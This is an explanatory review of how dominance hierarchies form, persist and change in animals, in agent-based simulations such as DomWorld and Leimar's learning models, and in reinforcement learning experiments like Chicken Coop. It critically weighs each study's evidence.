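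In laboratory experiments, conflict became much more frequent at the same ratio. Subordinates occasionally won, but the dominant fish were much more likely to drive them away. In Live Science's *Subordinate Fish Starve to Avoid Conflict*, Wong said that challenges and expulsions were extremely rare on the reef, probably because expulsion means almost certain death. This fits the argument that a threat of expulsion works only if life outside the group is much worse. So a threat can shape a fish's whole growth even if observers almost never see a dominant carry it out.

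Reef Builders reports that the gobies themselves regulated how much they ate. Without that evidence, their slow growth could also be explained by dominant fish keeping their closest rivals away from food. A goby that eats less gives up some growth but keeps its place in the queue, and it can grow again when the fish above it dies or grows larger.

According to *Social modification of growth in a cooperatively breeding cichlid* (Hamilton, Bender and Heg, 2007), theory predicts that such restraint can be evolutionarily stable, provided that the subordinates are a burden to the dominants, the dominants can punish them, the restraint is credible, and the animals are not closely related. Small size makes the restraint credible, because a goby cannot quickly make up months of lost growth and so won't be a serious rival soon. This partly solves the commitment problem, in which a dominant attacks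 early because it can't trust a rising subordinate to hold back.

When researchers placed two non-breeding clownfish in an aquarium with one anemone, the difference in size predicted which fish would win the contest and tended to predict how intense it would be. Breeding clownfish can shrink, and Mongabay reports that they were more likely to survive a heat wave if they shrank together with their partner. Shrinking together would preserve the size difference and might prevent conflict, but pairs that did so may also have differed in other ways that helped them survive.

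### Meerkats that grow to keep up

Meerkats in the Kalahari respond to a growing rival by growing faster. Huchard, English and colleagues (2016), in *Competitive growth in a cooperative mammal*, gave some subordinates extra food, so that they gained weight faster. In both males and females, same-sex rivals that did not get the extra food then ate more and grew faster too.

Because the researchers fed only one of the two rivals, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between their weights. Rivals in the same group might both grow quickly because food is plentiful.

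Newly dominant meerkats also went through a second period of fast growth. They grew more if the heaviest subordinate of their sex was close to them in weight. Dominant meerkats therefore seem to keep working to maintain their lead, as male guineafowl do when they chase the males ranked just below them. If two rivals each gain 10% in weight, their relative weights stay the same, but both have had to find more food.

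In the goby study, subordinates were catching up with a superior, and a subordinate gains little by continuing to catch up if its superior will expel it. In the meerkat experiment, rivals were catching up with the animals studied, and a meerkat that fails to respond may lose its place in the queue to breed. Restraint by the challenger and faster growth by the challenged animal can both keep the existing order in place, although faster growth takes a lot of resources.

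Strauss and Shizuka also predict that if animals rise mainly by outliving those above them, natural selection may favour a long life. If they rise mainly by overtaking others, it may favour fast growth early in life, when extra size can help them displace a dominant animal.

### Inherited rank and allies in spotted hyenas

A female spotted hyena normally takes a rank just below her mother's and can dominate much larger adults from lower-ranking families. Her rank therefore seems to follow a convention largely unrelated to her own strength. Family support helps uphold this convention, however, so strength still matters if allies count as part of it.

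*Social alliances improve rank and fitness in convention-based societies* (Strauss and Holekamp, 2019) uses records of wild hyenas covering 27 years and five generations. Females that repeatedly formed coalitions with their top allies were more likely to rise above their inherited rank. Changes in rank also affected how many offspring a female had over her life.

Allies may help a female to rise, but a female that is already rising may also attract allies. The records are observational, so they can't fully separate these explanations. But they show that the order can change without a change in either female's size or fighting skill, which is consistent with the model of coalitions.

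Hyenas drop in rank when females above them give birth, even if no one challenges them. Suppose a female ranks sixth, and each of the five females above her has one surviving daughter that ranks just below its mother. The sixth female now ranks eleventh. Strauss and Shizuka report that reproduction increases the differences between individuals and families in this way. A rise of one place can therefore benefit a female's descendants more than it benefits her, which gives her a stronger reason to challenge than her own share of food would.

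### What happens when a high-ranking animal disappears

Biologists can also open up a high rank by removing the animal that holds it. In one cichlid species, a subordinate male can change his appearance and behaviour and take over the top position within minutes of noticing the vacancy, according to Science News' *Macho Makeover*. Subordinate males are normally sterile, but earlier research had found that they can become fertile within a week. The University of Otago reports that lower-ranking fish in a sex-changing wrasse species also change their behaviour quickly when a disruption gives them an opportunity. Even a long-time subordinate may therefore be ready to act as a dominant almost at once.

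Williamson, Romeo and Curley (2017), in *Dynamic changes in social dominance and mPOA GnRH expression in male mice following social opportunity*, housed male mice in groups of twelve, which formed linear hierarchies, and then removed the top-ranking male. The males just below him soon attacked others more often. Although the second-ranking male already dominated the rest, he asserted his new position by force rather than simply inheriting the old dominant's relationships.

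In another cichlid species, which breeds in groups with helpers, subordinates also became more aggressive after they moved up, mainly towards fish next to them in rank, but then calmed down. We would expect this if the aggression served to settle relationships again. If higher rank itself made fish more aggressive, the increase should have lasted.

Group size also affected stability in this cichlid. When researchers repeatedly removed the breeding male and then either returned him or put in a new one, large groups were disrupted less than small ones but seemed slower to recover. A short study might therefore rate small groups as less stable and miss their faster recovery.

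Returning an animal to its group can be more disruptive than removing it. Groups of monk parakeets stayed relatively stable when researchers removed a single key bird, but after each of three reintroductions, the birds switched from attacking lower-ranking birds indiscriminately to bullying those ranked far below them. In Pósfai and D'Souza's model, returning a missing animal also doesn't necessarily restore the earlier ranks, though the model doesn't cover whom an animal attacks.

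### Peacekeepers and collapsing groups

In some monkey groups, a few powerful animals break up fights between others, which biologists call policing. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) temporarily removed three high-ranking males from a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. These males had done much of the policing. The remaining animals had more conflicts, played and groomed with fewer partners, and formed more closed cliques.

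Removing the males made life less peaceful for animals that weren't competing for their ranks. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, the males nearest in rank competed for the vacancy. The researchers could not remove policing from the group without also removing three powerful individuals with their own friends and enemies, which may explain part of the effect.

Policing also shows how capability can stabilise an order. A male that almost nobody will challenge can intervene in fights with little risk, while one only slightly stronger than the others would risk injury each time. The dominant male's strength may then protect weaker animals from each other, though nothing prevents him from using it against them.

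Captive groups of rhesus macaques sometimes collapse completely. Lower-ranking families attack a high-ranking family together, and animals may be severely wounded or killed. The order among families keeps individual subordinates in check, but a joint attack can overturn many relationships at once. The victims cannot leave the enclosure, so a fight that might have split a wild group can continue until caretakers step in.

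*Detection of social group instability among captive rhesus macaques using joint network modeling* (Beisner, Jin and colleagues, 2015) compared who attacked whom with who signalled submission to whom in four stable groups and three unstable ones. In stable groups, many pairs fitted the expected pattern, in which one animal threatened and the other signalled submission. In unstable groups, this pattern was weaker, and animals in a pair attacked each other more often than expected. Seven groups are too few to establish a reliable warning sign, but the results suggest that caretakers should watch whether subordinates still accept their position, because the number of attacks alone may not reveal that a hierarchy is weakening.

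This fits a broader conclusion in *The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies* (Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise, 2022). Strauss and colleagues summarise the review as finding that animals use different behaviours and signals to form a hierarchy than to maintain it. How quickly the regrouped mice formed an order is therefore weak evidence of how long that order would have lasted.

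### When growing strength leads to restraint, succession or fighting

Subordinates among the reef fish held back as they grew stronger. Expulsion meant almost certain death, and a subordinate that waited could expect to move up. Both conditions seem important, since a fish with no prospect of rising would have less reason to hold back, and one that could easily join another group would have less to fear from expulsion. Both sides could also judge fairly clearly from size who would win a fight.

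Orderly succession happened most easily when the top animal disappeared and the others already had a ranking among themselves. Even then, aggression rose for a time among the mice and the group-living cichlids. A strong subordinate could move up without beating its former superior, but its neighbours still had to accept its new rank.

Fighting was more likely when rivals were close in strength, as with the gobies at 95% of their superior's size, or when several subordinates could act together, as with the rhesus macaques. Alliances can also change ranks without the whole hierarchy collapsing, as they do among hyenas. A rising female hyena overtakes particular superiors, whereas members of a collapsing macaque group attack an entire family. Confinement may make the outcome worse for the macaques, but the two species differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

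The meerkats don't fit neatly into any of these outcomes, because the challenged animals responded by growing. A challenger that gets stronger therefore narrows the gap only if the animal ahead can't or doesn't keep pace.

Researchers identified most of these conditions by comparing species, and have rarely varied one condition at a time. An experiment on the gobies could do so by giving expelled fish access to a second coral with room for them. Subordinates should then be less likely to stop growing at 95% of their superior's size. If they still stopped there, the risk of death outside the group could not be the main reason.

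## Simulated animals that learn whom to fight

Giving a meerkat extra food changes its weight, but may also change its hunger and boldness. In a simulation, strength, memory and learning are separate numbers, so biologists can change one without changing the others. They can also remove a mechanism, such as the winner effect, and see whether a hierarchy still forms. However, some of the rules written into a simulation determine in advance how easily ranks can change.

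### DomWorld

The biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk developed DomWorld from simulations by Paulien Hogeweg, including one of bumblebee colonies that Hogeweg built with a colleague named Hesper. For most of the season only the queen reproduces, because she suppresses the workers in contests where each win makes the next more likely. As the simulated colony grows, the queen can no longer suppress every worker. Some workers rise in rank and begin to lay eggs, and the queen loses more often. The rules contain no signal for this change, which results from the growing number of workers.

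In *Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure*, Hemelrijk (2000) placed ten identical agents in a virtual space. In the simplest version, an agent attacks any other that comes close. The winner moves towards the loser, which turns and flees. Agents that stray too far from the group move back towards it.

Each agent has a dominance value, D, which stands for its capacity to win. Agent i beats agent j with probability Dᵢ/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ). The winner's value then rises by

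s × (1 − the winner's chance of winning beforehand),

and the loser's falls by the same amount. The number s represents the intensity of aggression. An upset therefore changes the values more than an expected win does. Hemelrijk gives the example of two agents with values of 2 and 1, when s is 1.

| | Stronger agent's value | Weaker agent's value | Weaker agent's chance of winning the next fight |
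|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fight | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| After an expected win | 2.33 | 0.67 | 22% |
| After an upset | 1.33 | 1.67 | 56% |

A single upset makes the weaker agent the favourite. If s were 0.1, the upset would raise its chance only to 36%.

At high intensity, the identical agents soon formed a steep hierarchy, and fighting declined. The decline was unexpected because the agents still attacked whoever came close. Frequent losers had fled to the edge of the group, where they met others less often, leaving the dominant agents in the centre. No agent in this version could learn to yield, though an observer might have concluded that subordinates had done so. A fall in fighting can therefore come from distance alone, without the default yielding that Drews's definition of dominance requires.

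Hemelrijk also tested agents that remembered each opponent separately instead of reading its current value. Their hierarchy was weaker. Each agent had different experiences and so formed different opinions of the others, and cycles could last a long time.

### A comparison with hens

According to Chase and Lindquist, DomWorld was one of the three winner-loser models that fitted the hen records poorly. Their test left out the agents' positions in space. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) included them in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*. They simulated 14 groups of four over 518 fights each, to match the hen records, and raised the intensity of aggression until the groups' hierarchies were as linear as the hens'. They then removed either the spatial positions, so that agents met at random, or the winner-loser effect, so that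 strengths stayed fixed.

| | Full model | Random meetings | Fixed strengths | Hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity (share of states that were fully transitive) | 98% | 99% | 96% | About 98% |
| Fights that reversed the pair's previous result | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 2% |
| Fights in an unbroken run of wins by one agent over another | 52% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk conclude that spatial interaction is essential for a highly linear and stable hierarchy. Without space in their model, reversals doubled but linearity rose slightly, so their results support the conclusion for stability but not for linearity. The model's match with the hens' linearity is also weak evidence, because Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk had adjusted the model to produce it.

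The runs of repeated wins are a better test. With six possible pairs, about 28% of fights would fall in such runs by chance if meetings were random, and the version without space produced the same figure. Agents that move around meet the same neighbour repeatedly, which brings the figure close to that of the hens.

The timing of reversals fits less well. About half the hens' reversals came in the first 60 interactions, compared with 9% in the full model. Since 60 interactions are 12% of the total, the simulated reversals were spread almost evenly and did not become less frequent as the hens' did. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest this may be because the limits they set on dominance values kept strong and weak agents from drawing further apart.

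The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her colleagues had already criticised DomWorld because ranks in it change too much. In *Analysis and Replication of Hemelrijk's DomWorld* (Bryson, 2008), she explains that the weaker agent always has some chance of winning and that upsets often change ranks. But in most primate species, a female's rank depends on her mother's, and whole families very rarely change places. Her group found that the explanation of why dominants occupy the centre still held when they removed these problems.

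*Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* uses similar rules and states that the random element is included to allow reversals. The frequent reversals in these models are therefore partly assumed, so they cannot show how often real ranks should change.

### An animal that learns from each round

In 2021 Olof Leimar, a zoologist at Stockholm University, published a model in which animals learn whom to fight and evolution shapes how they learn. Leimar and McNamara justify this approach by arguing that calculating the ideal response to every possible rival and history is probably too hard for animals as well as for modellers, so it is more realistic to assume that animals use a simpler rule that works reasonably well.

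Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, extended the model. Two animals meet and go through a series of rounds. In each round, both form an impression of their relative strength. About half the variation in these impressions reflects real differences, and the rest is error. Each animal then acts either aggressively or submissively. Its probability of acting aggressively is 1/(1 + exp(−L)), where

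L = f × G + (1 − f) × S + γ × the impression.

G is what the animal has learned from all its opponents, and S is what it has learned from this one. The number f sets how much it generalises, and γ sets how much weight it gives the newest impression.

An animal that acts aggressively gets a fixed reward, v. If both animals are aggressive, they fight, and each also incurs a penalty of about exp(opponent's strength − own strength). An animal that submits gets no reward and no penalty. The size of v evolves, and it reached 0.95 in one set of simulations for a follow-up paper, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022). At that value, a round of fighting is worth about −0.05 to an animal facing an equally strong opponent. If the two differ in strength by 0.5, which is one standard deviation in the population, the round is worth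 about 0.34 to the stronger animal and −0.70 to the weaker one.

| Opponent | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker by 0.5 | 0.61 | +0.34 |
| Equally strong | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Stronger by 0.5 | 1.65 | −0.70 |

Each simulated animal compares the result of a fight with what it expected. It becomes more inclined to be aggressive if the result is better than expected, and less inclined if the result is worse. The weaker of two animals therefore finds fighting unpleasant and learns to submit, while its opponent learns that aggression is rewarding. Animals can also learn by watching others fight.

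Animals inherit f, γ, v, their speed of learning and their initial tendency to be aggressive, and all of these can mutate. Each animal's strength is set at random, so evolution in the model can change how quickly members of a family give up but not how strong they are.

### How one defeat affects the next contest

The general part of learning, G, produces winner and loser effects. Suppose an animal starts with G and S both at 5, close to the initial values that evolved in the follow-up paper, and losing to one rival lowers both to −3. When the animal meets a stranger, its S for that opponent is 5, because it has learned nothing about the stranger yet, but its G is still −3. The table leaves out the impression of strength.

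| Degree of generalisation (f) | Chance of aggression towards the same rival | Chance of aggression towards a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 73% |

Without generalisation, the defeat affects only the loser's relationship with the winner. The more the loser generalises, the less aggressive it also becomes towards animals it has never met. Defeats by different rivals add up, because each lowers G again. If G fell to −11, an animal with f at 0.25 would be aggressive towards a stranger only 73% of the time. Winning has the opposite effect.

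In Leimar's 2021 model, very strong effects of this kind can slow or even prevent the formation of a hierarchy, especially in large groups. Strong loser effects can still benefit the loser if it has little to gain from further fights.

### Fighting in the middle and opting out at the bottom

Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups of eight competitors over thousands of generations. Each generation lived for one season, in which every pair had ten opportunities for a contest. Fights caused damage, which reduced an animal's strength and its chance of surviving to breed. Each group then produced 16 offspring on average.

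The researchers varied how much of this reproduction depended on rank (20%, 50% or all of it) and how they divided that part among the animals. They used four divisions, ranging from one in which shares rose in even steps from the bottom rank to the top to one in which the top animal got all of it. Combining these with the three percentages gave twelve cases.

Hierarchies formed in all twelve. Although the great majority of pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, stronger animals generally ranked higher. The average correlation between rank and strength was 0.85 to 0.89 in most cases, and 0.75 to 0.80 when only the top rank brought extra offspring, because the order among the rest then mattered less.

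When Leimar and Bshary made fighting harmless, the animals kept fighting, no hierarchy formed, and stronger animals no longer had more offspring. This agrees with the hawk-dove game, in which yielding to an aggressive opponent is the best choice only if a fight does enough damage.

Middle-ranking animals fought the most rounds, but in many cases those at the bottom suffered the most damage, because a weaker animal takes more damage in each round. Damage also weakens it further. If an animal fought an opponent stronger by 0.5 for ten rounds, the gap between them would grow to about 0.76, and the damage it took per round would rise from 1.6 to 2.1. Leimar and Bshary suggest that weak animals may limit their fighting to avoid this growing damage.

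Low-ranking animals gave up especially early when they could breed without winning. In a group where all eight animals survive and the top one takes all contested reproduction, contesting 20% of reproduction gives every animal 1.6 offspring and the top animal another 3.2. If everything is contested, the top animal has all 16 and the others have none. In the first case, a weak animal can keep its 1.6 by avoiding fights, and the bottom-ranked animals fought considerably less. Some submitted to certain superiors without ever fighting them. Leimar and Bshary call this opting out, meaning that the animal stays in the group but stops competing for rank.

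To check that learning caused the difference, the researchers let each survivor recover from its injuries and then meet a new opponent of exactly equal strength. Animals that had ranked at the top won more than half of these contests. Low-ranked animals lost much more often than they won, especially where opting out was common. So a low-ranked animal in this model may yield to a stranger as strong as itself.

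In their follow-up paper, dominants could interfere with subordinates' reproduction, though doing so also did the dominants some harm. Strong interference evolved only when a group's total number of offspring was fixed, so that other members gained whatever one member lost. When interference simply destroyed offspring, it almost disappeared. Settled hierarchies formed in both cases, so they did not depend on the subordinates' extra losses. Middle-ranking animals again tended to fight most, as in the pack of dogs in Rome, although the simulated animals did not differ in age.

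### Why evolution does not favour unbiased learning

*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) shows how rivals can exploit an animal that learns accurately which action brings the greatest reward. In the paper's example, five players repeatedly choose between two actions, and each earns one point for every other player who chose differently. If everyone chooses at random, each earns 2 points per round on average.

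If one player always chooses the second action while the other four learn, the learners adjust until both actions give them the same payoff, which happens when they choose the second action a third of the time. They still get 2 each, but the player that never adapts gets 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, because the others have learned to leave it the less crowded action.

An animal in a contest has a reason to keep pressing even when a round goes badly, because its rivals may learn to yield. Natural selection can produce such persistence by distorting how an animal values results. McNamara and colleagues applied this idea to the hawk-dove game, where their simulated animals inherited biases that could make the resource seem more valuable and injury less serious, or the reverse. If the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff (V = 2) and injury subtracts 4 (C = 4), an unbiased learner does better by yielding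 when rivals play hawk more than half the time. If the resource seems 22% more valuable and injury 18% less serious, yielding seems better only when rivals play hawk more than about 75% of the time.

A population tended towards a particular level of bias, but in several games individuals with a different bias could then do better than the rest. This pressure to diversify was strong in a game where animals searched for food or took it from others, and very weak in the hawk-dove game. It became stronger when fighting ability could evolve too. A distinct group of very poor fighters then appeared and quickly learned to avoid playing hawk. As with opting out, yielding suited them because they gained an advantage in other parts of life.

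All these effects weaken in larger groups, where one individual has less influence on what the others learn. But in a small group, a dominant individual may keep its rank partly because its rivals learned to yield to it when it was stronger or more persistent.

### What would happen if a subordinate grew

The learning models do not test that possibility. In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, a pair that has settled its relationship no longer interacts, and an animal's strength can change only through damage, not through growth or aging. These rules largely prevent reversals once a pair has settled, whereas DomWorld's rules produce them throughout a simulation. Neither model can therefore show how long a real order should last.

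The equations still give a rough idea of what would happen if settled pairs kept meeting. Suppose a subordinate's L towards its superior is −3, so it acts aggressively in about 5% of rounds. It then grows by two standard deviations, from 0.5 weaker than its superior to 0.5 stronger. With the weight on fresh impressions that evolved alongside the reward of 0.95, its chance of aggression rises only to about 7%. The subordinate learns nothing from submitting, because submission keeps bringing the result it expects.

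The order would outlast the superiority that created it, though probably not forever. The subordinate would still fight occasionally, and it would now find fighting rewarding while the dominant animal found it punishing, so both would begin to relearn. If the subordinate rarely fights, a reversal can take much longer than the challenge threshold would suggest, because the threshold assumes that the subordinate knows its new odds of winning.

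The learning rules used in this calculation evolved in simulations where animals did not grow. Leimar and Bshary suggest that the model could be extended to include lives of several years and the effects of age on aggressiveness, but their follow-up paper kept the single season. Strauss and Shizuka observe that researchers generally treat hierarchies as static for practical reasons, even though they know that ranks change. If simulated animals grew and aged, evolution would probably favour giving more weight to recent impressions, and their ranks might then follow changes in strength more closely.

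## The Chicken Coop experiments with reinforcement learning agents

In Leimar's model, stronger animals usually rank higher, so rank partly reflects who would win a fight. Rachum and colleagues removed strength by training identical agents in an environment called Chicken Coop, where fights have no winner. The agents still sorted themselves into ranks.

### Six agents and one choice

A Chicken Coop group normally has six agents. In each one-round episode, the program pairs them at random and each agent chooses hawk or dove. Before choosing, an agent observes only its opponent's identity, a number from 0 to 5. It doesn't see the results of their past meetings, so these can affect its choice only by changing its policy during training.

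Each agent has its own neural network. Rachum and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely but limits how much each update can change a policy. The agents update their policies after every 512 episodes, a period called a generation. An agent meets each of its five opponents about 102 times per generation. Agents train only with members of their own group, and the reward has no term for rank.

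An agent's aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. Rachum and colleagues define the rapport between two agents as the difference in how aggressive they are towards each other. If it is above 0.55, the more aggressive agent is dominant. For example, if A plays hawk in 80% of its rounds against B, and B plays hawk in 20% of them, their rapport is 0.6 and A dominates B.

### What each rank is worth

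The payoffs in each round are as follows.

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Play hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Play dove | −2 | 0 |

As in the usual hawk-dove game, the best reply is the opposite of the opponent's move. But two agents that yield earn nothing here, whereas in hawk-dove they share the resource. The unequal outcome, in which one agent presses and the other yields, gives the pair its highest combined payoff, 3, compared with 0 if both yield and −20 if they clash.

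Without ranks, an agent whose opponents play hawk with probability p earns an average of 5 − 15p by playing hawk and −2p by playing dove. These payoffs are equal at p = 5/13, or about 38%, where each agent averages about −0.77 and about 15% of rounds end in a clash. In a ranked pair, the dominant agent earns 5 and the subordinate earns −2, an average of 1.5.

An agent's payoff in a group depends on how many of its five opponents it dominates.

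| Rank in a linear group | Opponents it dominates | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 |

Only the bottom agent does worse than the −0.77 it would average without ranks, and this is because the hierarchy is linear. If dominance formed enough cycles that three agents each dominated three opponents and the other three each dominated two, every agent would earn either 2.2 or 0.8, and the group's total would be the same. Taking turns would give every agent 1.5, but these agents cannot see whose turn it is.

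The bottom agent still has no reason to rebel on its own. If a dominant agent yields in a share y of rounds, its subordinate earns 15y − 10 by playing hawk and 2y − 2 by playing dove. Hawk is better only if y exceeds 8/13, or about 62%, so a dominant agent could yield in more than half of its rounds without making a challenge worthwhile.

The 0.55 threshold allows a lot of fighting. If two agents with a rapport of 0.6 choose independently, they clash in 16% of rounds, slightly more often than a pair without ranks. Rachum and colleagues report that their groups converged strongly, so most pairs probably fought much less.

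### How equal agents become ranked

The payoffs turn small accidental differences into ranks. Suppose A plays hawk against B 45% of the time, while B plays hawk against A 30% of the time. B can then expect −1.75 from hawk and −0.9 from dove, while A can expect 0.5 from hawk and −0.6 from dove. Training therefore moves B towards dove and A towards hawk. Each agent's shift strengthens the other's incentive to keep shifting, until A almost always plays hawk and B almost always plays dove.

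All 300 groups that Rachum and colleagues trained settled into a hierarchy. The groups produced 248 different hierarchies out of 32,768 possible ones, and the most common appeared in only three groups. Just 17 of the 248 contained cycles.

If a coin toss had settled each pair, only 2.2% of six-member hierarchies would have been transitive, or five or six of the 248. In fact, 231 were. An agent's relationships with different opponents must therefore be connected. A likely cause is that each agent uses one network for all five opponents, so learning to yield to one may make it more likely to yield to the rest. This would resemble the generalisation that produces loser effects in Leimar's model. Rachum and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, giving each agent a separate network for each opponent should make cycles much more common.

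Each agent's rank appears to be purely a matter of chance. Six agents can form 720 linear orders. If these were all equally likely, and each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared in only one group, the other 283 groups should produce about 234 different linear orders. They produced 231. The reunited cichlids, by contrast, returned to their old order much more often than chance would predict, because the fish differed from one another.

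Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, found a similar split between two agents trained to cross a grid. They rewarded each agent for reaching the opposite side and penalized it heavily for collisions and slightly for every step of delay. Although the starting positions were symmetrical, one agent learned to go straight across while the other stepped aside or waited. The agent that happened to reach its goal first in training became the one that went straight.

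Reddi and Vinnicombe used a different learning algorithm, deep Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Their result suggests that dominance within a pair does not depend on PPO or on Chicken Coop's exact payoffs. But an experiment with two agents cannot show whether a larger group would form a linear hierarchy. The agent that yielded still reached its goal, so yielding only delayed it.

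### The comparisons with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with the 14 groups of hens that Chase and colleagues had observed. In both cases, average aggressiveness fell in steps from the top rank to the bottom. This is weak evidence of a deeper similarity, because the comparison included only agent groups with linear hierarchies, and a linear hierarchy produces even steps by itself. The six agents in such a group dominate five, four, three, two, one and no opponents, so once the group settles, they play hawk in about 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of rounds.

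The study also compared where cycles occurred in 30 groups of 12 agents and 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But this would also happen if cycles fell at random. Of the ten positions that a cycle of three neighbouring ranks can occupy in a group of 12, only one includes the top rank, while three include any given rank near the middle.

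For this comparison, Rachum and colleagues also chose the learning rate (how much each update changes the networks) to make the agents as similar to the mice as possible. It was 15 times the rate in their main experiment. A stronger test would fix the learning rate first and then check whether the agents matched a species that wasn't used to choose it.

### What happens when agents cannot identify each other

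To test whether a hierarchy depends on recognising opponents, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten groups at each of 11 levels of accuracy, from always correct to always random. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the higher their rapport became.

Since the researchers changed only the accuracy of identification, the result is good evidence that identification helps cause the hierarchy. But part of the fall in rapport may come from mistakes during play. An agent that has learned to yield to A will sometimes play hawk against A if it sees the wrong number. Training agents with blurred identities and then showing them the correct ones would show how much of the order they had failed to learn.

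In theory, some dominance could survive even if agents could not identify one another. Suppose two of the six agents always play hawk and four always play dove. A hawk averages 2 and would get −0.4 by switching to dove. A dove averages −0.8 and would get −1 by switching to hawk. No agent would gain by being the only one to switch. A hawk faces a dove in eight of the 15 pairs, and those pairs would count as dominance relationships even though the hawks treat everyone alike. A complete hierarchy needs identification because agents in the middle must play hawk against some opponents and dove against others.

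Animals may recognise some groupmates but not others, which is different from occasionally mistaking one for another. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) models this in a hawk-dove game where agents can remember only a limited number of identities and choose which ones to remember. They can adjust their move to an opponent only if they remember it. This may be closer to a hen's situation in a large flock.

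Identifying opponents doesn't always benefit a group. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents chose their partners and could see each partner's recent actions. When they saw only the last action, adding the partner's identity significantly reduced mutual cooperation, to less than 30% of interactions. Defecting agents had learned to pick out partners that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see five or ten past actions, identity no longer made a clear difference.

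In both games, identities help an agent find opponents it can exploit. In Chicken Coop, exploiting an opponent that yields raises the pair's combined payoff from 0 to 3. In the game that Son and colleagues used, exploiting a cooperator lowers the combined payoff from 0.4 to 0. Whether identification benefits the group therefore depends on the payoffs.

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) removed identities from a different task, in which agents on a grid all try to reach the same goal. With identities, the agents coordinated well on small, uncrowded grids, less reliably under some other conditions, and hardly at all on large or crowded grids. Without identities, these phases disappeared, and the success rate no longer varied with crowding.

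This result resembles the Chicken Coop result, but the labels in the two experiments gave different information. Yamaguchi's agents all shared one network, and the label identified which agent the network was controlling. Without that label, two agents that observed the same thing had the same policy, so they could not develop separate roles. Chicken Coop agents have separate networks, so they can become different even without labels, and their labels identify the opponent. Both experiments suggest that stable roles require some difference that learning can build on, but only Chicken Coop tests whether agents need to recognise a rival.

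Yamaguchi attributes the phases to small differences between agents, which cause each agent's learning to keep changing the problem the others face. The evidence for this mechanism is less clear than the evidence that the phases disappeared, because the main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether the size of the learning updates varied little or a lot after the labels were removed.

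### Passing an order to new agents

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could survive when most of its members were replaced. They trained ten groups until each had settled, then moved up to four experienced agents from a group into a new one and filled the other places with untrained agents. Each newcomer took over the number of an agent left behind. They repeated this 30 times for each original group and each number of experienced agents.

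After training the newcomers, the researchers looked only at pairs of newcomers and counted how many had the same dominant member as the corresponding pair in the original group. By chance, half would match. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median share of matching pairs was 80%.

This is surprising because the experienced agents had no direct information about those pairs. An agent's network determines only how that agent plays against each opponent. The information must therefore have reached the newcomers indirectly, probably through how the experienced agents treated them.

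The table shows what would happen if the experienced agents had ranked second and fifth in a linear group.

| Newcomer takes the place of | Second-ranking agent plays | Fifth-ranking agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | Dove | Dove |
| Rank 3 | Hawk | Dove |
| Rank 4 | Hawk | Dove |
| Rank 6 | Hawk | Hawk |

The newcomer in first place learns that playing hawk works against both experienced agents, while the one in sixth place learns that it works against neither. If they generalise to opponents they know less well, the first will tend to play hawk against the sixth. The experienced agents treat only the newcomers in third and fourth place alike, so chance would decide which of those two dominates the other.

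This explanation also roughly predicts the size of the effect. Two newcomers receive different treatment whenever an experienced agent ranked between them in the original group. If the two experienced agents come from random ranks in a linear hierarchy, this happens for half the newcomer pairs on average. If different treatment always reproduces the old relationship and chance decides the other pairs, an average of 75% of pairs would match, and the median group would match in five pairs out of six (83%), close to the reported 80%. The same reasoning predicts an average of 67% with one experienced agent and 83% with four.

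Rachum and colleagues suggest that newcomers could pass the order to another group, and so on indefinitely, until the hierarchy no longer depended on any particular agents. They did not test this, and errors would probably accumulate. If each transfer kept two agents, reproduced all relationships involving them, and reproduced 80% of those among the four newcomers, it would preserve 92% of the group's 15 relationships. If errors were independent, only about 59% of relationships would match the original after ten transfers, not much better than chance.

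The experienced agents enforce the old hierarchy by playing as before. A newcomer that plays hawk against its superior gets −10 instead of −2, so it soon learns to yield. But the clash also reduces the superior's payoff from 5 to −10. If the newcomer kept playing hawk, a superior that was still learning would do better to yield. Rachum and colleagues describe training only the newcomers at this stage. If the experienced agents had stopped learning, they could never have started yielding, which would have helped the old hierarchy persist.

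### How stable the hierarchies are

Rachum and colleagues describe the hierarchies in their main experiment as stable, but those agents learned very slowly. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents seemed to settle firmly into a rank for some generations, then left it and settled into another. Rachum and colleagues compare these shifts with rank changes in animals, but don't report how often the shifts happened or at what learning rates.

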